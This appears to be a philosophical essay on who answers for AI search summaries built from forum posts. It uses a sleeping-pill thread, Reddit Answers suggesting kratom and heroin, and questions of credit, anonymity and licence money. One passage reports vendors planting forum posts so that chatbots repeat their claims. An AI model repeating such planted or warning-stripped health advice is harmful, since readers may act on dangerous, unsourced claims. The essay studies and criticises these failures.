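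The difficulty becomes practical when the stranger wants the answer corrected. He can tell the chatbot that it left out the doctor, and it may apologise and write a better answer. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that, without some stored memory, such a correction lasts for one conversation and helps no other user. The next person to ask about sleeping pills may get the original answer. Even if the chatbot asserts things in some partial sense, it can't withdraw a claim from everyone who might receive it.

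### The company's word, given through a proxy

Because the company can withdraw an AI answer, the answer is plausibly the company's word. In 2013 Nickel suggested that a machine's speech could work like that of a child on an errand. In Williams and Bayne's version of the example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Nickel thought responsibility for a machine's speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

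Later defenders have narrowed or extended the idea. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes. Chirag Arora's version is so broad that talking clocks count as proxies too.

Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot often has no clear principal. The father knew what his daughter would ask for, but a chatbot generates its sentences without direct human involvement, and nobody at the company has heard of the stranger or his pills. The police case avoids this problem only because the department has endorsed everything in advance, which the makers of general chatbots have not done.

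They also raise a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion, and a chatbot seems to do more than that. But a proxy who is free to choose her own words makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks, so she needs the abilities that critics say chatbots lack.

These objections count against treating every sentence from a chatbot as the company's considered statement, but they are weaker for search products. When Google puts a summary at the top of its results page, or Reddit publishes an answer on its own site, the company has decided to offer that text to the public as an answer. Its position is closer to the police department's, though the company would surely deny having endorsed every word.

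AI companies commonly display a warning that answers may contain mistakes. In an example of Hinchman's, a speaker says that philosophers discussed the Liar Paradox much earlier than his listener thinks, then adds, "But don't take my word for it", and names a book. Hinchman thinks the speaker has taken back the telling but kept the assertion. A warning beside an AI answer might likewise mean that the company isn't offering the reader its word. But the warning doesn't give the reader anyone else's word instead, including the woman's.

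### Nobody's word

An AI answer may be nobody's testimony. Fintan Mallory thinks that people who talk to a chatbot are playing make-believe, in which the machine is a prop and its assertions belong to a fictional character. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot is less like a pocket calculator than this view implies.

Reynolds's explanation doesn't depend on make-believe. In his account, a language model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". People check and correct one another, and their writing contains the results. A model can learn those results without becoming a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim. What it learns is valuable only if the people who wrote the training text were correcting one another against the facts. A model trained on propaganda would inherit text that its writers had adjusted to please an audience.

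Reynolds predicts that training will preserve the general patterns in what people write more reliably than the sources, exact quotations and known objections. From the sleeping-pill thread, a model would learn that people often come off such pills slowly, but lose the information about who said so and who disagreed. Retrieval should help with these losses because it gives the system access to the record. Reynolds sets out ways to test this prediction, which fits models' familiar tendency to produce convincing references to papers that don't exist.

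His description seems right for absorption. No contributor has given her word for a sentence that a model composes from the faint influence of millions of posts. But the AI company is answerable for its system's answers, whether or not they are its assertions. Suppose a fault makes an electronic road sign show "BRIDGE OPEN" when the bridge is closed. Nobody at the council asserted that it was open, but drivers can still rightly ask the council to correct the sign, because the council put it there for them to rely on and can switch it off. An AI company likewise offers its system for people to rely on and can switch it off.

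### Who answers for a changed claim

Whoever changes a claim becomes answerable for the changed version, and a contributor stays answerable only for what she told the people she addressed. If an AI system made the change, the company that built the system into a product and offers it to the public is answerable. When someone challenges the AI's answer, the company can't refer them to the contributor, because she never made that claim, has no special ability to defend it, and can't correct the answer.

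The same rule applies to users. If the answer mentions a doctor but a man tells his sister that she can just stop, he has made a new claim, and it would be unfair to blame the company for it.

The woman is answerable to the other members for her account of how she stopped. If one of them asks how large each step was, she should answer, or admit that she has forgotten. She isn't answerable for the sentence about people who stopped all at once. When a summary of her experience is accurate, the company has to show that she wrote the original account and that it bears on the stranger's question, but only she can say whether what she described happened.

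The man who joked about flushing his pills didn't tell anyone anything, at least in Hinchman's sense, because he didn't intend anyone to believe it. The claim first appears as advice in the AI answer. The company can't refer anyone who challenges the claim to him, because he gave no testimony and the chain ends with the company's own product. A newcomer to the forum who took him seriously could still complain that the joke was careless under that question, but the man could meet that complaint by adding a line saying he wasn't serious.

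The pharmacist's responsibility depends on who is asking. If an answer accurately quotes his warning about seizures after long use to a man who has taken the same kind of pill for years, that man comes close to being someone the pharmacist addressed, so the pharmacist should stand by the warning. If the answer drops "after long use", the company is responsible for the broader claim. The company also makes a new claim if it writes that "a pharmacist advises" against stopping. Forum readers knew only that someone with a handle said he was a pharmacist. The answer presents his profession as a fact, so the company should be able to say how it knows.

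A fourth member might make up a story that a herbal tea let him give up his pills in a week with no trouble. An AI answer then correctly reports that one user credits a herbal tea. Nobody changed his claim, so he can't say that the company misquoted him. The people in the thread have the clearest complaint against him, because he lied to them.

Whether the stranger can also complain to the man who lied depends on how much it matters whom the man was addressing. On Hinchman's view, the stranger can't complain of being misled in the way that the members can. But Angus Ross, whom Goldberg quotes, thinks that anyone who makes an assertion entitles witnesses to assume she has the authority to make it, and that if they act on this and it turns out badly, "at least part of the responsibility will lie with" her. Ross seems closer to the truth about a public lie, since the man knew that people he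 would never meet might read it and believe it. Because he lied, his claim to be left alone should be much weaker than that of an honest contributor whose words spread further than she intended.

If the company's answer states that herbal tea lets people stop within a week, and leaves out that one user said so, the company has made his report its own claim. It is then responsible for that claim even though the lie was his, and he is no less responsible because the company is too.

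Contributors can also retract what they have said. The woman might relapse and write beneath her old comment that she was wrong to think she was finished with the pills. If someone in the thread then asks her to defend the first comment, she can point to the second. If an AI system retrieves only the first, the company is repeating a claim that she withdrew and no longer has to defend.

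## Harm to readers through a contributor's words

Suppose the stranger believes the AI answer, throws his sleeping pills away and has a seizure. He can hold the company responsible for what it told him, and he has no complaint against the woman who tapered her dose over eight months. But she might be horrified to learn that her story helped put him in hospital, and might think the company had wronged her as well as him. Reddit's AI search feature came close to this kind of case in October 2025.

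### Reddit Answers on heroin and kratom

A healthcare worker noticed that Reddit's mobile app had placed links to AI answers below a thread in the Family Medicine subreddit. One answer was titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that it suggested kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some American states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The first post the answer cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, according to the worker's account, which Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reproduces.

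The worker then asked about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis and recovery services. Another, printed in Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*, reported that one user credited heroin with saving their life but had also become addicted, and quoted the user: "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances."

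The answer doesn't explain what "those instances" were. The healthcare worker, who followed the link, thought the post encouraged people to replace their prescriptions with heroin. Someone who saw only the answer might read the same line as a bitter remark by a person in pain.

A single comment is also a poor guide to what Reddit's users say about heroin. *Reddit mentions of Heroin* (2025), an alert from the American drug-monitoring project NDEWS, found that many commenters blamed injecting the drug for infections and hormonal problems, and that many who wanted to quit had trouble finding the information they needed.

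In another medical answer, about fever in a newborn, Reddit Answers mixed correct steps with potentially dangerous ones, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*. A frightened parent would have trouble telling them apart.

Moderators of other health forums joined the complaint. They could delete a comment that recommended heroin, but they could not flag a bad AI answer, such as one quoting that comment, or switch the feature off in their communities. They also worried that readers would think a medical forum endorsed whatever appeared on its pages. The Family Medicine subreddit put a notice at the top of its page asking members to disregard anything Reddit Answers told them.

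Reddit responded within days. A spokesperson told 404 Media that "Related Answers" on sensitive topics would no longer appear on the pages where people read conversations. The feature already excluded private and adult communities, along with some mature topics. The change the spokesperson described affects only where answers appear, so a person who types the same question into Reddit Answers may still get the same reply. Futurism described the change more broadly, as stopping the system from weighing in on controversial subjects.

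Google later withdrew its own health feature based on forum posts, whereas Reddit has been extending its AI search. In September 2026 it planned to test an "Ask" tab that puts AI answers beside ordinary search results, according to changelogs collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). The monthly changelogs from June to October 2026 announce no setting that lets moderators turn off AI answers. Reddit is able to offer such controls, since it gave moderators settings for video comments in June.

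### Whether anyone was injured

None of these reports identifies a reader who took heroin or kratom because of the answers. The OECD's *Reddit AI Chatbot Recommends Dangerous Drug Use*, an entry in an AI incident database, labels the harm as physical injury. But it describes only people exposed to a risk, and an AI system wrote the explanation for the label.

People have been seriously harmed after taking advice from AI systems elsewhere. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT and then ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. When Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in 2026, none repeated the mistake, and Illingworth was more concerned about what their answers left out. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny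 After Teen’s Overdose* is about a teenager who had often asked ChatGPT about sedatives, alcohol and kratom.

Neither account connects the advice to a forum post. If a post had influenced the answers through training, nobody could have traced them to it, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. The danger to someone like the stranger is at least realistic. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes a 2024 study that gave AI systems questions from Reddit's recovery forums. Clinicians often rated the answers as warm and high-quality, but the researchers also found some that endorsed detoxing at home in cases that would have needed medical supervision.

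The best-documented case of a writer in the woman's position comes from medicine. In 1980 the drug researcher Hershel Jick and his assistant Jane Porter published a one-paragraph letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the records of nearly 12,000 hospital patients who had received at least one dose of a narcotic painkiller, they had found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. NHPR's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets* (2017) reports that drug companies used the letter to suggest that their new opioids weren't addictive, and that citations of it rose sharply after OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s.

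The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 of the 608 articles that cited the letter did not mention that the patients were in hospital. David Juurlink, who led the count, believes these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors about long-term use, though one letter can hardly have caused it alone. Jick told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by CBS News, that he was "essentially mortified". None of the companies had ever asked him about the letter.

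### Being made a means of harm

The patients who became addicted have a much more serious complaint than Jick does, but he seems to have one too. People misquoted him and used his work on drug safety to make drugs more dangerous.

The argument for such a complaint begins with people's interest in not becoming the means by which someone else gets hurt. A man bakes a cake for a school fair and labels the box as containing walnuts. The woman running the stall finds the labels untidy and throws them away. A child with an allergy eats a slice and nearly dies. The stallholder has badly wronged the child, but the baker can also object, because he took care that his cake wouldn't hurt anyone and she removed that protection without asking him.

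The argument also assumes that the contributor wrote to help, or at least for people who could judge what she said. Forum advice often fits this description. Takizawa (2026), in *Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety*, examined 1,065 posts from Reddit's mental health forum and their highest-ranked replies. The most common recommendation was to see a professional, and most of the practical advice agreed with clinical guidelines, though in crises some replies lacked the urgency the guidelines call for. The study did not measure motives, but people who tell a stranger to see a doctor are probably trying to help.

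The AI answer must also have left out something that made the post safe to read. In the sleeping-pill thread, it left out the eight months, the doctor, the warning and the pharmacist's correction of the joke. If the stranger is hurt because he acted on what remained, a post the woman wrote to keep people from hurrying has helped make him hurry. If the company could have prevented this with reasonable care, it has wronged her as well as him.

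This complaint, unlike one about misrepresentation, doesn't depend on attribution. It would hold even if nobody at the fair knew who baked the cake. An AI system that retrieved the woman's post and turned it into unsourced advice would say nothing false about her and wouldn't speak in her name, but it could still make her post a cause of somebody's injury.

In the Reddit Answers case, the argument gives the people whose posts caused the alarm surprisingly little reason to complain. If the kratom post really did urge people to stop their medicines, an answer that repeated this advice did what the post's writer wanted. The same is true of the heroin post if the healthcare worker read it correctly. But if its writer was describing a desperate period and never meant to recommend the drug, the answer presented a confession as a suggestion, and the writer could object. Any members who had replied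 with warnings could also object, but their complaint would be that the system left out their help.

The argument is also weak for posts used only in training. Each post influences the finished model so little that nobody could say the stranger was hurt through the woman's words. The argument doesn't cover every injury that follows from a post, either. If the answer had included the eight months, the doctor and the warning, and the stranger had followed it and still had a seizure, her post would be one of the events that led to his injury. But the company wouldn't have wronged her, because it removed nothing she had written to protect him.

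### Whether the complaint matters

People take a good deal of trouble in ordinary life to avoid being the cause of someone else's injury, which suggests that the contributor's interest in avoiding it is not too slight for anyone to owe her something. It can seem slight because the stranger had a seizure while she lost nothing, and dwelling on her feelings while he lies in hospital can seem self-absorbed. But someone who gives a neighbour leftover paint stripper in a jam jar labels the jar, mainly for the neighbour's sake but also because he would hate to be responsible for blinding somebody.

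The company also needs to do little extra to respect her interest, since it already owes its readers the care that would protect her. Her complaint is still separate from the stranger's. If the company apologised to him and paid his medical bills, she could still ask it to stop using her post in that way.

A contributor whose words harm a reader will probably never find out, but she can still be wronged. Suppose a baker's cake hurts a child at a fair. He emigrates the next day, and his sister decides not to tell him about the child, to spare him distress. He would be distressed because his cake hurt a child, and that is true whether or not he hears of it. He can be wronged without knowing it, just as a woman can be when her neighbour secretly reads her letters.

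The comparison with libraries and gossip is more difficult. A reader may get hurt following an old first-aid manual from a library, yet few people would say the library had wronged the manual's author. However, the library lends the whole book, with its date and warnings. The case would be different if a librarian cut out the page on when to call an ambulance.

Gossip removes warnings too. A friend of the woman's might tell somebody at work that she stopped taking her pills and has never slept better. If that person then stopped their own pills all at once and had a seizure, the woman could reasonably be angry with her friend. The comparison suggests that this kind of wrong is common and that people usually forgive it, because a friend repeats a story once or twice and can't check every retelling. It doesn't excuse AI companies, because a company may repeat the same mistake to anyone who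 asks and can test its product for missing warnings before release.

The contributor therefore still has a complaint, but it is minor unless someone is hurt. Even then, it is less serious than the injured reader's.

### Agent-regret and moral luck

If the woman did learn about the seizure, her friends would tell her that it wasn't her fault. They would be right, but she might not feel much better. In his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that the passengers and onlookers don't, because he hit the child. Williams called this agent-regret. Other people try to talk him out of it, yet they would think less of him if he soon felt no worse than a bystander.

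Agent-regret differs from guilt, which involves the thought that one did wrong. Jick's reaction contains a good deal of agent-regret. He told NPR's *Morning Edition* that he would never have published the letter had he known what would follow. He also insisted that the letter didn't support the companies' claims.

Williams's driver raises the problem of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses the term for cases in which people are correctly judged for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. Most people believe that they can't be blamed for what they don't control, but they blame a drunk driver who kills someone far more than one who gets home safely. Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds of moral luck, and the most relevant to forum posts is resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out.

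Forum posts are subject to resultant luck. Two people may write equally sensible comments about the same pills. An AI system uses one comment because it has more votes, leaves out a line and contributes to an injury, while the other comment goes unnoticed. It would be unfair to blame either writer, since they acted equally well, but only the one whose comment was used has a reason for agent-regret.

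David Enoch accepts that agent-regret is often appropriate but thinks Williams drew the wrong conclusion from it. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), he distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. People can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for things they wouldn't otherwise have to answer for, such as what their child or their country does, or consequences of their own acts that they neither intended nor foresaw. These things lie in the penumbra of a person's agency, around its edge. They are outside her control but closer to her than to a bystander.

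A mother whose small son kicks a ball through a neighbour's window may have supervised him well. When she goes round and says "We'll see to that", she takes on an obligation to pay for the glass. Enoch thinks that people sometimes have a duty to take responsibility in this way. On his view, the lorry driver isn't to blame for the child's death, but he could be blamed for shrugging it off, which he does control. This explains the driver's position without making his blameworthiness depend on luck.

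The woman with the sleeping pills is further from the injury than the driver, who was at the wheel. A company's product selected her post and removed her warning before the stranger read it. If the stranger wrote to her, it would be decent of her to say she was sorry, and perhaps to add a line to her old comment. But she has no duty to search AI answers for traces of everything she has posted. If she did, few sensible people would give advice at all. Her kindness in answering him would not relieve the company of any responsibility.

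### Complicity

A person can also share responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden, in which so many planes took part that any one crew made little difference. He argues that each crew member was still accountable, because accountability depends on intentionally taking part in a joint act, which a person can do even if the result would have been the same without him.

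On Kutz's view, contributors aren't accountable for the bad advice of a model their posts helped to train, because they didn't intend to take part in giving it, although "my post made no difference" would be no excuse. They wrote to other people on a forum, and most of those who posted before AI answers existed couldn't have intended to help produce one.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing can make a person complicit, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's intention or dislikes it. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much she contributes, whether she shares its purpose, and how responsible she is for her contribution, which depends on whether she acted freely and on what she knew or should have known. If she had no way of knowing that she was contributing to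 a wrong, she isn't blameworthy, regardless of the other factors.

Their view is more demanding for someone who posts today. She may well know that AI systems use Reddit and sometimes drop warnings. But this knowledge is very general, like a locksmith's knowledge that one of his students may someday burgle a house. It gives her a reason to write clearly and to mention the doctor in the same sentence as the eight months, but it doesn't make her complicit when a company keeps the eight months and leaves out the doctor.

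### A careful post, a reckless post and a lie

The woman took care, so she bears no blame for the stranger's seizure. Suppose instead that another member, who has never taken sleeping pills, writes, "Just stop. Doctors only taper you so that you keep coming back." He believes this but hasn't checked it. An AI answer repeats his advice, and the stranger has a seizure.

Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, considers drivers who neglect to have their brakes checked. Two drivers may be equally negligent, but only one may find a child in the road when his brakes fail. The reckless member is like that driver. He was already at fault when he posted, because anyone in the thread might have believed him, and he would have been just as careless if nobody had. Because of the injury, he has more to answer for and owes the stranger an apology, even if it doesn't show that he is a worse person than someone who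 wrote the same thing and was ignored.

The pharmacist would have corrected him on the forum, but the AI system left the correction out. This counts against the company, but it doesn't excuse him, because he had no right to rely on a stranger to make his advice safe. The company's failure doesn't reduce his blame, since blame isn't a fixed quantity that the two of them divide. He also can't complain that anyone used his post against its purpose, since he wanted people to stop at once and the reader did.

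A contributor can still take responsibility afterwards. William Powell, who wrote *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a manual of violence and sabotage, came to think it should go out of print. According to Truthdig's *‘Anarchist Cookbook’ Author Wants Book Pulled From Print*, he couldn't withdraw it because he didn't own the copyright. He made his case in the press instead. A forum member has an easier task because he can edit or delete his comment, but this won't change a model that has already learned from it.

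Someone who lies does not have the excuse of an honest mistake. The man who made up the story about the herbal tea knew that readers might act on it, so he is to blame for deceiving them whether or not anyone comes to harm. If a reader does, the presence of an AI company between them matters much less than it does for the careful woman, because the reader was hurt by the belief the man set out to create.

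Some people now write deceptive posts mainly for AI systems to read. In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, 404 Media reported. Companies that sell these products had been planting posts so that chatbots would repeat them. "Companies are using us for AEO (answer engine optimization)", the moderators wrote, as quoted by TechSpot.

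Companies that plant forum posts to sell their products can't say that an AI answer used their words in a way they never intended. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the sellers are the principal wrongdoers, and an AI company that knows about the planted posts and does nothing to filter them is complicit in the deception. The forum's honest members have a complaint against both, since the sellers are exploiting trust that those members built up over years.

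### What contributors themselves may suffer

A contributor can also be harmed when a reader is hurt, though the company is not always at fault. If an answer quotes her accurately and carefully, and an angry reader sends her threats, the reader has wronged her, but the AI company may not have.

The contributor might be blamed for the reader's injury. The moderators in the Reddit Answers case feared something similar for their community when they objected that readers would think it endorsed the answers. Their worry was reasonable, but none of the reports describes a reader who blamed the forum or the people whose posts the answers used.

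Harassment is a familiar danger for people who deal with health information on Reddit. In Science News' *Meet three moderators fighting disinformation on Reddit’s largest coronavirus forum*, one moderator withheld his full name because he was harassed on the site every day. He was harassed for moderating during the pandemic, not because of AI answers, but his experience shows how much hostility a person can attract there. If an AI answer displays a contributor's handle, an angry reader can see whom to target.

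The best evidence of distress is still Jick, who spoke of "a lot of angst" decades after his letter appeared. He had signed the letter and testified in a lawsuit over the marketing of painkillers, so he could hardly avoid knowing how others had used it. Someone who posted under a handle years ago will seldom learn that an AI answer used her comment, let alone that a reader was hurt. This spares most contributors the distress but also makes any cases of it hard to find.

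## Credit, anonymity and payment

The woman who posted about sleeping pills might be alarmed to find her handle in an AI answer, even if the answer reports her post accurately and helps the stranger, because anyone can click on the handle and read everything else she has posted.

Another contributor might complain that an AI answer didn't credit him. For example, a retired plumber spends several weekends working out why one make of boiler knocks at night, and posts the fix, which nobody else has written down, on a repairs forum. An AI system then gives the fix to thousands of homeowners without mentioning him. He would like the answer to include his username, and when he reads how much Reddit earns from data licences, he wonders whether he should get some of the money.

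Credit and payment both conflict with privacy, though advocates for contributors often ask for all three. A company can't credit the woman without exposing her or pay her without finding out who she is.

### What a handle does

A handle lets a contributor build a reputation without giving a legal name. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* (2024) reports that volunteers on Stack Overflow earned points that sometimes helped them get a job. It also quotes the site's chief executive as saying that people still want to "get recognized" for what they contribute. The plumber doesn't need a job, but he may enjoy being the person the regulars ask about boilers.

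A forum poster isn't owed credit for everything they post. If they write only that boilers need a yearly service, an AI answer can repeat it without mentioning them, because thousands of people have said the same. Their claim to credit is stronger when more of the answer comes from them and when the information would have been harder to find elsewhere.

A company can easily acknowledge the poster when its system has just retrieved his post. Leaving him out is at least ungracious, even where no Creative Commons licence requires attribution. If the model instead absorbed the post during training, the most the company can offer is a general acknowledgement that its model learned from forums.

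A handle also helps the reader, because the homeowner can look at the plumber's other posts, see whether people thanked or corrected him, and perhaps ask him a question. The homeowner can't do this if the credit goes only to "a forum user" or to the platform. Reddit has been seeking credit for the platform. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that its executives want chatbots to show when Reddit is the source of an answer and to send people to the site. This would bring Reddit visitors but do little for the plumber's reputation.

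The same handle makes a distortion worse. Suppose the plumber wrote that the boiler must be cold before anyone opens a certain valve, and an answer drops that condition. He would be annoyed if the answer credited "some users", but if it gave his handle, people who know him would think he had become careless, and anyone who got scalded could contact him about it. The handle may also make the bad advice more convincing, because an identifiable person with a long record seems to support it. A company that shows handles therefore has to be more careful with the posts it credits.

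### The amateur artist and the vulnerable poster

In *Studying the Amateur Artist* (2002), Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at Georgia Tech, discusses the conflict researchers face between crediting people and protecting them. She had learned to disguise the people she wrote about. At a conference in 2001, two humanities scholars who didn't know each other told her almost the same story. Each had recorded conversations in public chatrooms and later failed to find many of the participants. Both had published the conversations under the participants' online names because they thought the participants deserved credit for creative work.

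This seemed unethical by the rules Bruckman knew, but she came to think the rules were incomplete. She proposed thinking of internet users as amateur artists whose work is "semi-published", somewhere between a private letter and a printed book. Amateurs may deserve credit as professionals do but, unlike most professionals, they often don't realise what publicity can do to them. The same person may therefore deserve credit and need protection.

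Bruckman says that when the risk is low, researchers should ask people whether they want to be identified by their real name, their pseudonym, both or neither. When the risk is higher, researchers should probably use no names, and should explain this before people agree to take part. She thinks a study of a support group for a serious disease can probably never count as low-risk. By this test, the plumber could be credited, but the woman with the sleeping pills would usually be better off without credit.

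Some people in her position would still ask to be named. Elizabeth Reid, whom Bruckman quotes, studied an online site for survivors of abuse, and some of them would speak to her only if she named them. Reid agreed, but later thought she had been wrong to. She worried that people online can feel so removed from their ordinary lives that they insist on exposure that later harms them. That is a reason to check again that someone wants to be named, but it seems a weak reason to overrule an adult who has thought it over.

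Bruckman describes four levels of disguise. With no disguise, the researcher uses names with permission and leaves out anything harmful. With light disguise, the researcher names the group and changes people's names but may quote them exactly, so an outsider could find them with a little effort. Heavy disguise hides the group as well, avoids any quotation that a search could trace, and may introduce false details, such as a different disease. Moderate disguise mixes light and heavy disguise. A heavily disguised account can include more, because readers can't connect an embarrassing detail with anyone.

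The heaviest disguise doesn't work for AI advice, because replacing the woman's sleeping pills with another drug would protect her but endanger the reader. Hiding the forum would also protect her, but nobody could then check the answer against the thread. An answer that removes her handle but links to her post protects her less than Bruckman's light disguise, because a reader can find her with one click.

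### Tracing disguised quotations

Removing both the handle and the link may not be enough to hide a poster's identity either. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tested how well researchers had hidden the Reddit users they wrote about. He collected 22 research reports, including three that quoted posts word for word without usernames. In the other 19, the researchers claimed to have reworded the posts. He took phrases of more than ten words from each report and looked for the originals with Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, which searched a separate copy of the site.

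He found original posts behind all three reports that quoted exactly and behind 11 of the 19 that reworded. His counts for individual phrases add up to 38 of 41 exact quotations and roughly 53 of 135 reworded ones. One report had reworded a twenty-word phrase only by adding an adjective, and another had changed little except punctuation. A third had reworded its quotations well enough that his searches failed, but it had printed the titles of the threads they came from. When he couldn't find a report's sources, the report had often drawn on a dozen or more subreddits, or its researchers had searched for their own reworded phrases before publishing.

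Deleting a post didn't reliably hide it. Reagle was able to trace phrases from four of the reports to posts that their writers had since deleted, because the separate copy of Reddit had kept them.

One person did this small test by hand, and search tools have changed since. Reagle also didn't try to identify the people behind the accounts, and he knew of no user who had been harmed by a research report. But since AI retrieval matches posts by meaning, a light rewording probably protects people less now than it did in 2022.

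When an AI company rewords a contributor's post, moving further from what she wrote hides her better, but moving too far misrepresents her. Several of the researchers Reagle interviewed had struggled with this. Often the best solution is to leave out details that the reader doesn't need. "One person tapered off over eight months with her doctor's help" is accurate and could describe many people. Adding that she was a midwife on night shifts in a small fishing town would be just as accurate, but her neighbours might recognise her.

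Anonymizing everyone would also be a mistake. One report in Reagle's collection named two well-known Reddit users, who welcomed the attention it brought them. Another used material from a subreddit, and a moderator there thanked the writer for using it.

### An alias joined to a real name

An AI answer can expose a contributor by connecting facts she had not connected herself. In June 2026, a user of Google's forum for AI developers complained of this in a thread called *AI Overview Content Theft Report*. The user first objected that AI Overviews were rewriting the user's posts and crediting the forum without linking to the original post or mentioning its author. The user then alleged that an overview had identified the real person behind the user's alias. The allegation is unconfirmed, and the user admits having written the real name in one of the posts.

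A person can demand credit and object to being identified without contradiction. Like a novelist who publishes under a pen name, they may want the credit to go to their alias and not want a search engine to attach their legal name to it.

The admission is a bigger problem for the complaint, since anyone who read the post could have made the connection. But it still matters how easily people can find something. If a woman tells her book group that she writes the anonymous gardening column in the local paper, and a member puts this on a poster in the high street, she can fairly object even though she told the group herself. If the allegation is true, Google's overview did something similar by showing everyone who searched for the alias a fact that had been in the middle of a forum post. The user also claims that this breaks European data protection law, which is a separate question.

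### What the licences are worth per post

Reddit's quarterly results group data licensing into "other revenue", which consists mainly of licensing, according to PPC Land. Other revenue was $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Reddit's results. Rijo (2026) reports, in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, that it reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026. Over the four quarters to September 2026, it totaled roughly $166 million, calculated by subtracting advertising from total revenue of about $3.09 billion.

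If all $166 million came from data licences, and Reddit kept nothing for its costs and split the money equally among 27 billion posts and comments, each would earn about 0.6 cents for the year. If the woman with the sleeping pills has written 200 comments, her share would be about $1.20.

Dividing by the number of visitors gives similarly small amounts. Each of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors would receive $1.27. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* gives 514.6 million weekly visitors for the second quarter of 2026, each of whom would receive 32 cents. These figures are rougher, because many visitors have never posted and many people who posted no longer visit.

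The estimated average per post is probably too high, since "other revenue" includes more than licences. A note in Reddit's annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *3. Revenue* (2026), gives a narrower figure. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected to earn $118.9 million in 2026 from existing long-term contracts, mainly content licences, which is 0.4 cents a post. It expected only $24.8 million from the same contracts in 2027, so later income depends on renewals and new deals.

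The assumption that every post is worth the same matters more. If half of the $166 million went to the most useful 1% of posts, each of those would earn about 31 cents a year, and a plumber who had written 500 of them would get around $150. Nobody outside the companies knows how unevenly the value is spread, and perhaps nobody inside does. None of these sums includes what AI companies earn from their answers, which could be much more than they pay for the posts.

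### Arguments for paying contributors

Some people think contributors are owed money because Reddit exploits them. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that this can happen even in a deal that both sides agree to and gain from. For example, a driver who charges a stranded hiker £400 for a lift to the next village exploits him, even though the hiker is glad of the lift.

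Most contributors, unlike the hiker, could have kept quiet, and they got free use of a forum where other people answered their questions. The charge fits better for people with less choice, such as patients with rare illnesses, and perhaps for the volunteers whose unpaid work keeps a forum worth licensing. According to Fortune (2026), Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said of the site's volunteers, "They're not on our payroll, and they don't want to be." That is probably true of many of them, though Reddit has an interest in believing it.

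Effort alone doesn't earn a wage, so the argument that work deserves a fair return doesn't show that the plumber should be paid for the several weekends he gave up. If a man washes his neighbour's car without asking, the neighbour owes him only thanks. The plumber got a similar return when people thanked him, remembered his handle and helped him with his laptop. AI answers reduce that return because homeowners get their boilers fixed without visiting the thread. Recognition is most of what he has lost, and credit would restore more of it than a payment of a few cents would.

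The argument from enrichment is based on what the platform gained, even if the posts took little effort to write. Reddit's chief executive told investors on the company's second-quarter results call that "the value of authentic human conversation continues to rise" as the internet becomes more automated, according to the transcript. Contributors supplied that conversation. Profiting from someone doesn't always create a debt. A café that sells more coffee because a busker plays outside owes him nothing. But if the café records him and sells the recording, he can reasonably ask for a share.

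Reddit is closer to the café that sells recordings, and it has made a similar argument against Anthropic, which it accuses of unjust enrichment for using posts without paying. If profiting from other people's posts can create a debt, Reddit needs to explain why it owes none to the people who wrote them. It can reply that paying for the servers and engineers justifies keeping a large share of the money. The royalty-free licence gives it a good legal defence against anyone who demands the rest, but doesn't show that the division is fair.

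### Replies to the case for payment

The most natural reply is that posts were gifts, but a giver can still object to some uses of a gift. The woman on the health forum was more like someone who takes a casserole to a bereaved family than someone who gives a coat to a charity shop. The coat's donor can't ask for the money when the shop sells it, because she knew it would. If the family's lodger sells the casserole at the market, the woman who made it can object, because she wants the family to have their dinner, although she probably doesn't want the money herself. The comparison counts against paying contributors a wage, but it gives some support to spending part of the licence money on the forums and the people who use them.

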